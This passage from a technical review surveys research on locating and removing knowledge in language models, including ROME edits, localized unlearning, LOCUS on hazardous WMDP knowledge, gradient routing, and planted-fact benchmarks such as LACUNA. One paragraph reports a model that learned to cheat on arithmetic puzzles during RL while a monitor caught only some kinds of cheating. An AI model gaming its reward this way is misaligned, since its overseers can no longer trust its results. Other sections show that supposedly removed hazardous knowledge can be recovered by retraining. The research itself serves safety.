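| Factors in the regression | Variation explained |
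|---|---|
| Tracing score | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing score explains only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation in edit success. These figures exaggerate the contrast between layer and tracing score, however, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The choice of layer probably explains so much because edits to the last layer did worse, and there was little other variation for the tracing score to explain.

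Further experiments used three more editing methods and four variants of the task. The table shows the goal of each variant for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Variant | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
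| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy |

Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. The tracing score added at most 3.2 points, even though much of the variation remained unexplained. The connection was strongest for fact forcing with ordinary fine-tuning, where the score added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 elsewhere. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and has little practical use. The tracing score was almost uninformative for erasure, where one would most expect the storage location to matter.

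The results were similar with another dataset, another model and another way of locating facts. The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters.

### Overriding a fact from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. This is possible because later layers and the final answer depend on the sum in the residual stream. Suppose that layer 16 adds 4 to the score of "Spain" and nothing else favours either country. An edit that adds 6 to "Sweden" at either layer 6 or layer 20 makes "Sweden" win by 2, even though layer 16 still adds 4 to "Spain". An edit before layer 16 can also work indirectly, by changing that layer's input.

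Erasing a fact has the same ambiguity. We can bring the score of "Spain" back to zero by deleting the 4 at layer 16 or by adding −4 at layer 6. The two edited networks give the same answer to the tested prompt, so we cannot tell from that answer which edit removed the stored fact. The networks could still give different answers to a prompt that activates layer 16 without activating the edited key in layer 6.

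Hase and colleagues summarize their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because swapping whole layers of a transformer usually damages the model badly. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, so a successful edit adds no evidence for a claim about where a fact is stored, although many studies have treated it as evidence.

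### Unlearning inside and outside the storage region

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, represented by a forget set of examples, and keeps the rest, represented by a retain set. Localized unlearning changes only the weights that seem to store the forget set, in the hope of preserving the model's other knowledge.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first tested three existing methods for choosing those weights. They used Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which had learned 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and tried to make the models forget a tenth of these, the forget set. Each method picked the 10% of value vectors it ranked most relevant to the forget set. A value vector is the fixed vector that one MLP neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Unlearning in a random 10%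 of value vectors balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods. Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the methods to value vectors, which may have put those two at a disadvantage.

These methods may have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built a case in which they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the retain set alone, then chose 10% of its value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set. Everything the model learned from the forget set was therefore in that region. They then ran unlearning twice, once inside the region and once in a different random 10%.

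The table gives the area under the curve of forgetting against retention, averaged over five seeds. Higher is better. WGA raises the loss on the forget set, NPO and DPO treat the forget set's answers as negative examples, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations.

| Unlearning method | Llama, storage region | Llama, other region | OLMo, storage region | OLMo, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
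| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The storage region and the other region each did better in four of the eight comparisons, and no difference was statistically significant. Five seeds are too few to detect a very small advantage, but the differences are too small to matter in practice.

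Linear algebra suggests why the other region works. Suppose two value vectors both have activation 1 on a question, and training added a vector d to the first. Subtracting d from either vector restores the old output. On an input where the activations are 1 and 0, only subtracting d from the first vector restores it. But 10% of Llama's value vectors is about 1,400 per layer, so many combinations of edits could cancel the change on all the relevant inputs. Lee and colleagues also trained each region to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. The other region reproduced them about as closely as the storage region did.

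Lee and colleagues conclude that localized unlearning may fail because no region is uniquely responsible. This is true of removal, but in their experiment only one region stores what the model learned from the forget set, because by design the models before and after that training differ only there. Restoring that region's old weights exactly would undo the training on every input. But unlearning methods don't have access to the old weights, and they can reach the same scores by changing any one of many regions. Those scores are based on the model's outputs, so they don't show whether changing a given region erases the knowledge or overrides it.

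In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also knew where their facts were stored, but the storage site predicted the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 targets. They propose choosing weights by the predicted effects of the unlearning update, with a penalty for damage to other abilities. For two closely related unlearning objectives, the chosen sets shared only about a quarter of their weights. So the best place to unlearn may depend on the unlearning method as well as the knowledge being removed.

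### Editing where the model looks facts up

The best evidence that location does matter comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which divides factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLP blocks add what the model knows about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the activation at the subject's name. In the extraction stage, later components turn this information into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods measure only the effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the extraction stage. Editing the extraction components could block one way of giving the answer but leave the knowledge in place.

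For facts about athletes, they defined the lookup layers as those where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rises quickly. For more varied facts, they looked for MLP blocks that affect the answer mainly through the extraction components. They then fine-tuned three language models to give new answers, changing only the selected components. In comparison runs, they instead fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, an equal number of random weights, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks or the whole model.

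When the researchers asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format instead of using the original prompt, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer more often than any alternative, by more than 40 percentage points. Later training restored up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes of the early layers could still recover the old sport almost perfectly after tracing-based edits, but mostly recovered the new one after edits to the lookup layers.

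However, most choices of components did about equally well when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, or of every athlete in one of the other two sports.

These results do not contradict those of Lee and colleagues, who compared two regions that were both scattered at random over all layers. Both regions contained value vectors from the lookup layers and from other layers, so the comparison could not have revealed an advantage for lookup layers. Guo and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, which required edits to hold in other formats and survive further training. Components that look equivalent on the original prompt can differ under that criterion.

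Their evidence supports a claim about a stage of the computation, but it does not show that the lookup layers are a unique location, even under the stricter criterion. The lookup layers did better than the tested alternatives, but nobody compared one half of these layers with the other. If each half alone gave an equally robust edit, the choice of location would still be arbitrary.

### Are capabilities easier to locate than facts?

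Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that researchers can locate capabilities but not individual facts. They reworded each of 1,000 facts four times and located all five versions in GPT-J with three methods. If a method finds where a fact is stored, rewording the prompt should not change the result much. But the average overlap was at most 37.3% for any method. (The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures, and this is the maximum in both.)

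The usual checks were also weak. Setting the located neurons to zero made the correct answer less likely for 72.4% of facts, but zeroing random neurons did so for 82.6%. Doubling the located neurons' activations helped for 85.1% of facts, compared with 72.3% for random neurons.

Huang and colleagues locate a capability by averaging each neuron's estimated contribution over a whole dataset and keeping the neurons whose averages stand out. They report an overlap of 96.42% for GSM8K, a set of elementary math problems, and find that the selected neurons also matter on other datasets that test the same capability.

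Much of the contrast between facts and capabilities may come from differences in averaging. Each fact was located using a single prompt, but each capability was located using an entire dataset. Averaging over 1,000 independent examples reduces random error by a factor of about 32, so the capability results would agree better even if capabilities were no more localized than facts. A fairer test would average the results for each fact over many rewordings of its prompt.

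High overlap shows that the set of neurons is reproducible, but not that it is specific to the capability or that it is the only set sufficient for it. The neurons may be general-purpose, as Li and Subramani found for attention heads and MLP blocks.

### LOCUS

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, make the most detailed recent case for localization. Their method, LOCUS, targets hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, measured with the multiple-choice test WMDP. They pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patch activations from each question into the other. They then give each module (one weight matrix in an attention or MLP block) a score that combines necessity and sufficiency. The score is high if the harmless activation lowers the model's preference for the correct answer to the hazardous question and the hazardous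 activation has the opposite effect on the harmless question.

LOCUS then finds the directions that best separate hazardous from harmless activations in the selected modules. It removes the parts of these directions that do not overlap with general abilities, and finishes with a short round of unlearning on about 1% of the weights in those modules. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Correct answers on WMDP | General ability retained |
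|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 100% |
| Raising the loss, all weights | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Changing internal representations | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

The removal was also specific. When the target was biology, accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.8% to 37.8%, but accuracy in cybersecurity and chemistry fell by less than one point each.

Das and Roy compared the selected modules with random sets of the same size. The selected modules generally had a larger effect when the sets were small, and the gap narrowed as the sets grew. This is good evidence that the choice of modules matters, but it does not show that the selected set is the only one that works. Showing that would require a deliberate search for another set with a similar effect, like the search for a second circuit in GPT-2.

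Other results suggest that such a set may exist. The top 20% of modules accounted for only 47–58% of the total measured effect, depending on the model. These percentages add up effects measured one module at a time, which can miss modules that back each other up. When Das and Roy repeated the localization with different seeds, two runs shared on average 65–74% of their combined modules, possibly because, they suggest, runs exchange modules with similar roles. LOCUS also slowed but did not prevent the recovery of the removed knowledge. It therefore finds a good place to intervene, but Das and Roy do not claim to have found an isolated circuit.

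*LACUNA (2026)* warns against a tempting shortcut: checking one localization method against the weights that another method selects measures only whether the two agree.

### Knowledge that shares its representation

Even a correctly identified location may be impossible to edit without damaging other knowledge stored there. Suppose the knowledge to be removed lies along (1, 0) and some useful knowledge along (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first direction leaves (0, 0.8) of the second, so the useful knowledge loses 36% of its squared length. Das and Roy measured this overlap between hazardous knowledge and general abilities at 0.19 to 0.32, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular subspaces) to 1 (full overlap). LOCUS protects general abilities by leaving the shared part unedited, which may be one reason the hazardous knowledge can return.

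Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether such entanglement means that removal causes more collateral damage. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia. For a share of training that ranged from none to all across the models, they directed what the models learned from biology articles into a small set of weights. The longer they did this, the further apart a model's final activations for biology and other articles were.

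They then removed biology from each model with three unlearning methods, using no information about how the models had been trained. With two of the methods, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much performance on other topics as the most entangled one at the same level of forgetting. With the third, the loss was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. It also concentrated biology in fewer weights, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of entanglement and localization. Still, all six models had the same data and unlearning methods, so the difference must come from the models themselves. In an ordinary model, it may be possible to find weights that store biology, but not weights that store only biology.

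### Locations that move during training

Localized unlearning locates a capability in the current model and then trains the model further. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, and repeatedly measured the effect of each connection between components. The circuits changed substantially, even for a task on which the model was already over 85% accurate. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLP blocks.

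Some of this movement may be measurement noise. Even when the weights stayed the same, circuits found from different samples of a task's data differed, more for attention than for MLP blocks.

Chen and colleagues identified 800 components that were important for a task and fine-tuned only those. On arithmetic, this worked better than updating the whole model, but no better than updating 800 randomly chosen components in the same proportions, so the benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights.

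Unlearning results depended on the kind of ability targeted. The scores below are the share of target questions the model no longer answers correctly and its accuracy on a separate question-answering task.

| Target and updated components | Target forgotten | Other task retained |
|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge, located | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Biology knowledge, random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Copying a repeated sequence, located | 95.5% | 36.7% |
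| Copying a repeated sequence, random | 95.2% | 35.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the slightly larger advantage for biology to the greater stability of MLP blocks, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. On this view, the original location stays useful because it moves little. The advantage is only about two points. In a preliminary test on arithmetic, they trained the whole model, then located the circuit and used that location to guide a new run from the start. This improved accuracy on both the target task and the other task.

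A location can be correct for one set of weights and out of date after a few hundred more training steps, so a localization claim should include the model version it applies to.

### Knowledge that survives unlearning

In a large model it is hard to tell whether unlearning has erased knowledge or only suppressed it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough that they could read the knowledge directly from the weights. The networks learned to report whether their inputs satisfied at least one of several logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The first layer's weights show which neurons detect which clause.

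Kodama and colleagues removed one clause with three methods, adjusting them so that the network stopped recognizing that clause but still recognized the others. They then measured the cosine distance between the weights that encode the clause before and after removal, which is 0 if the weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Positive neurons detect clauses, and negative neurons suppress false alarms.

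| Unlearning method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss on the clause | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Subtracting the weight change that strengthens the clause | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Training a new network without the clause | 1.013 | 0.989 |

The two methods that edited the existing network left the encoding almost unchanged, although the outputs suggested that the clause was gone. Cosine distance ignores length, so it would miss a uniform weakening of these weights, but the pattern that identifies the clause was still there. In many of these networks, later training made the clause recognizable again, sometimes even when the training data contained no examples of it. The weights mostly moved back along the path they had taken during unlearning.

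Testing the outputs alone would not have distinguished the three methods. Reading the weights does, but nobody can yet do this for a clause-sized piece of knowledge in a large language model. Guo and colleagues' probes are a partial substitute. They can reveal knowledge that remains in the activations after an edit, but if a probe finds nothing, the weights may still store that knowledge.

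## Models whose storage location was fixed in training

Developers can avoid searching for a location by choosing one before training and letting only certain data change the weights there. The choice is arbitrary because many parts of a network would serve equally well. Researchers still need to test whether the knowledge ended up in the chosen part and nowhere else, which they can do by deleting that part. Such models can also provide a ground truth for judging localization methods, because researchers know the location without relying on the method they are testing.

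### Choosing which weights learn from which data

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead made the changes depend on the kind of example. In its simplest form, the method updates a weight w by

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, η is the step size, and the mask m is 1 if the example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. All the weights still help to compute the output.

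Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the image. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. A separate decoder that received only the second 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The separation depended on routing, because without it an encoding learned from one group of digits was good enough to reconstruct the other group.

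Routing can also give meaning to a single coordinate of the residual stream, which usually has none in an ordinary language model. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let the word "California" train only the first coordinate in 13 of the 20 layers. They could then steer the model towards writing about California by adding a number to that coordinate. The coordinate also became associated with words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

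One way to remove a capability is to add extra neurons to a model, route the unwanted data to those neurons during training, and then delete them. Researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters that learned from children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, deleting the neurons removed more of the model's ability on such stories than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did. The advantage remained after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But the routed model was worse at other stories, and this drop in performance grew with the amount of data routed.

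A larger test showed that the rest of a network can come to depend on the chosen neurons. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on biology texts (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text and tried to restore its biology knowledge by retraining it on two biology texts. Afterward, the loss on biology texts was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, but the loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher.

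### Examples that the labels miss

When labels are incomplete, gradient routing can do better than filtering because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have trained the chosen weights, those weights also help predict similar unlabelled examples. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less from those examples.

Suppose a model's knowledge of a topic is r + f, where f is a reserved weight we will delete and r is a weight we will keep. Both start at 0, and training pushes their sum towards 1. Labelled examples change only f, and unlabelled examples change both weights equally. If half the examples have labels, f grows twice as fast as r, and training ends with f = 0.67 and r = 0.33. Deleting f then removes two-thirds of the knowledge. If we instead filter out the labelled examples, the unlabelled ones train r alone until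 it reaches 1, and the model has all of the knowledge.

Absorption requires the reserved weights to be active on unlabelled data. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an earlier design that has a separate module for each type of data and runs only one module at a time. DEMix treated unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones, so the main module learned them alone. As a result, deleting the forest module removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

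### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduces a stricter version that reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and divides the training data into three kinds.

| Training data | Weights that compute the output | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled for keeping | All except reserved weights | All except reserved weights |
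| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Switching off the reserved weights on some ordinary data (the second row of the table) forces the other weights to learn ordinary predictions in full, so they don't come to depend on weights that will be deleted. If the reserved weights instead always contribute 0.3 to a prediction whose correct value is 1, the other weights need to learn only 0.7, and deletion leaves the prediction at 0.7. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reports such co-adaptation when repeated texts were routed to one set of neurons and all other texts to another. As training went on, deleting the first set did more and more harm to general performance.

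Shilov and colleagues also changed where the mask applies. The original method usually blocks gradients at a layer's activations, which also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets unwanted data change some of the weights meant to be kept. The new method computes all gradients normally, then discards those for the weights that should not change.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that learned from stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. To measure how much Spanish the other weights learned, they deleted the reserved weights, then found how much Spanish an ordinary model had to train on, alongside English, to reach the same Spanish loss. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion,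 its Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

Their measurements also support the absorption explanation. Spanish text processed without masks produced larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved part than in the rest of the model.

In their second experiment, they removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared this method with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure means successful removal in the case of biology, but damage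 in any other subject.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that filtering improved general knowledge, because the compute it saved was used to train the models on other articles. Selective masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and did less damage to related sciences than the strict filter, but it was the only method that reduced general knowledge.

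Part of this removal was a failure to learn biology. Even before deletion, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues also tried a version with more reserved neurons and fewer masked weights. The equivalent figure for that model was 70% before deletion and 12% afterwards. This version removed less biology in the end, but it is better evidence of localization because the model had much more biology to lose.

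The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other articles until their biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after selective masking, 350 after strict filtering and 325 after weak filtering. It took only 50 steps for a model that had learned biology normally and then lost it through RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts internal activations. Because the masked model was somewhat worse in general, they repeated the test with filtered models that had stopped training early and had the same general performance. The masked model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but its biology improved faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

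### Larger models and fine-tuning

The method has since worked in much larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the labels were complete, deleting modules gave results close to training a new model on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, an 800-million-parameter model with modules deleted performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model at 60% of its training, while a model trained on filtered data performed as well as one at 85%. Roland and colleagues think absorption probably explains this advantage over filtering, but they have not tested this. They also do not know whether the separation would survive later training, such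 as teaching the model to follow instructions.

Researchers can also reserve new weights when they fine-tune an existing model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to a frozen model with 8 billion parameters and trained them on arithmetic puzzles that the model could pass by cheating. A monitor detected only one kind of cheating, and the examples it flagged could change only one of the two sets. Deleting that set after training reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero. When both sets were trained on all the examples, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion, so the result depended on routing the flagged examples to one set, not just on deleting some of the new weights. Ward and colleagues also used a version of the method to fine-tune a model with 32 billion parameters.

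### Planting facts to test localization methods

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localization methods on models trained to memorize sentences in chosen weights. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly selected a small share of a model's value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then scored each localization method by recall, the share of the selected vectors that it found. A method that picked 1% of the vectors at random would have an average recall of 1%.

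In a second test, Chang and colleagues used texts that the models had memorized during ordinary training. Nobody knows where the models store these texts, so they switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could still recite. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that the best method selected made the model forget 57.7% of the memorized tokens on average. But the same neurons also mattered for other memorized texts, so even this method did not find a location specific to one text.

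### LACUNA

*LACUNA*, published in July 2026, applies the idea of planted facts to unlearning. It continued the training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with information about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. It divided the people into six groups and gave each group a mask that covered a different, randomly chosen 5% of the individual weights. The masks left out the last two layers and a few other parts of the model. Text about a person could change only the weights in the mask for that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight.

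Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set. An unlearning method should therefore change weights in the forget set's three masks and leave all other weights unchanged. To measure this, the developers scored every weight by how strongly unlearning had changed it or reversed its earlier change. For example, if planting the facts moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.13 and unlearning then moved it to 0.11, unlearning reversed two-thirds of the change.

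The localization score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget masks has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight outside them, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The developers tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the best result for each unlearning method.

The paper tests three existing methods. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, edits MLP matrices in five layers. MemFlex uses gradients to select modules, and SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely. A fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the forget masks and can change only the weights in them. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. "Recalled" is the share of an answer's tokens that the model still predicts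 correctly.

| Method | Recalled from forget set | Recalled from retain set | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO suppressed most of the answers but changed weights inside and outside the masks almost indiscriminately. Its localization score stayed between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of information and both models. It suppressed phone numbers more than OracleGrad did, with the smaller model recalling 1.7% after SimNPO and 6.3% after OracleGrad. But SimNPO lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

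The developers then tried to recover the facts by fine-tuning each model to answer questions about other invented people and prompting it 200 times for each person in the forget set. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, followed by SimNPO, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many.

The advantage did not hold for phone numbers or driver's licence numbers, for which SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally resistant. Both methods leaked the licence numbers of the same people, so some facts may be harder to remove. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers despite a localization score of 0.500, so a low score does not always mean that the facts will return.

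### What a mask records

A mask records where the planted facts were allowed to change the model, but the model may store them partly elsewhere. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by two weights, say the weights start at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. A planted fact requires a product of 6 but can change only w₂, which rises to 3. Ordinary data can change both weights, and might later move them to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, which still gives 6. Restoring w₂ to 1 then gives 3 instead of the original 2, because part of what the network learned from the planted fact is now in w₁, although that fact never changed w₁ directly.

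This could happen in *LACUNA* because training on ordinary text continued alongside the planted facts. Freezing all the other weights prevented it in Chang and colleagues' experiments, and training the storage region last prevented it in Lee and colleagues'. *LACUNA* is closer to ordinary training, but its ground truth is less exact.

An exact mask shows which weights changed to add a phone number, but the model also needs other weights to recognize the person's name and turn the retrieved information into words. The weights that changed would therefore not produce the number in a different network.

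OracleGrad's high score is also little evidence that it can find anything, because it cannot change weights outside the masks. A method that changed 83% of the masked weights and nothing else would score 0.915 whether or not it removed any facts. How well OracleGrad forgets and how little it leaks are more useful evidence, but these results do not isolate the effect of location either, because the other methods differ from it in their training objectives as well as in the weights they change. A better control would use OracleGrad's objective with equally large masks in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found no advantage for the storage region, but they did not test whether the knowledge could return.

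Choosing individual weights at random also makes the test unusually hard for methods that select whole modules. About 15% of the eligible weights in any large matrix belong to the forget masks, so no choice of matrices separates masked from unmasked weights. The developers also checked whether precision was higher within the modules that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had edited, and it was not. But a rank-one edit like ROME's cannot closely follow a random pattern of individual weights.

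*LACUNA* therefore gives strong evidence that many different weight changes can suppress an answer. It gives weaker evidence that few of these changes erase the underlying fact, because that evidence rests mainly on the leak tests, and SimNPO and OracleGrad showed no difference for two kinds of information.

### Do the results apply to ordinary knowledge?

Planted facts may be easier to separate from the rest of a model than knowledge it learns normally. Ghosal and colleagues trained small models on 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached a random string of tokens to each story. They used two localization methods to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated text. Removing the memorized stories did more damage to the models' general abilities than removing the random strings, and one of the methods worked very well on the strings but did not work well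 on the stories.

They attribute this to entanglement, meaning that a model can memorize a natural sentence by reusing the features it already has for understanding language. They prove that, in a simplified linear network, training does not converge to a solution that separates memorization from language understanding. Phone and licence numbers are more like the random strings, so a method that removes them may not work for knowledge of a subject such as biology.

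The masks may also force the model to store facts in an unusual way. With masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights, neither *LACUNA* model memorized enough of the planted information to be useful. Even with 5%, the models memorized less than models that could use all their weights. Ordinary training may therefore spread such facts over more weights, and *LACUNA* acknowledges that knowledge in these models may not be very localized.

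Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence that tests with planted text are still informative. They compared five localization methods on two tests, one using planted sentences and the other using texts from ordinary training, and both tests ranked the methods in the same order. A method that is good at finding where planted sentences are stored is therefore more likely to find neurons that matter for naturally memorized text. However, both tests concerned memorized sentences, and their agreement does not show that each natural text has its own location.

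Failure on planted facts is harder to interpret, because a method that cannot find randomly scattered weights might still find ordinary knowledge if training tends to store it in particular layers or neurons, as the results on lookup layers suggest. *LACUNA* also reports on models trained with masks made of whole attention heads and neurons, which memorized about as much as the models with scattered weights. Running the same unlearning methods on both kinds of model would show how much the methods' scores depend on whether the planted weights are scattered or grouped.
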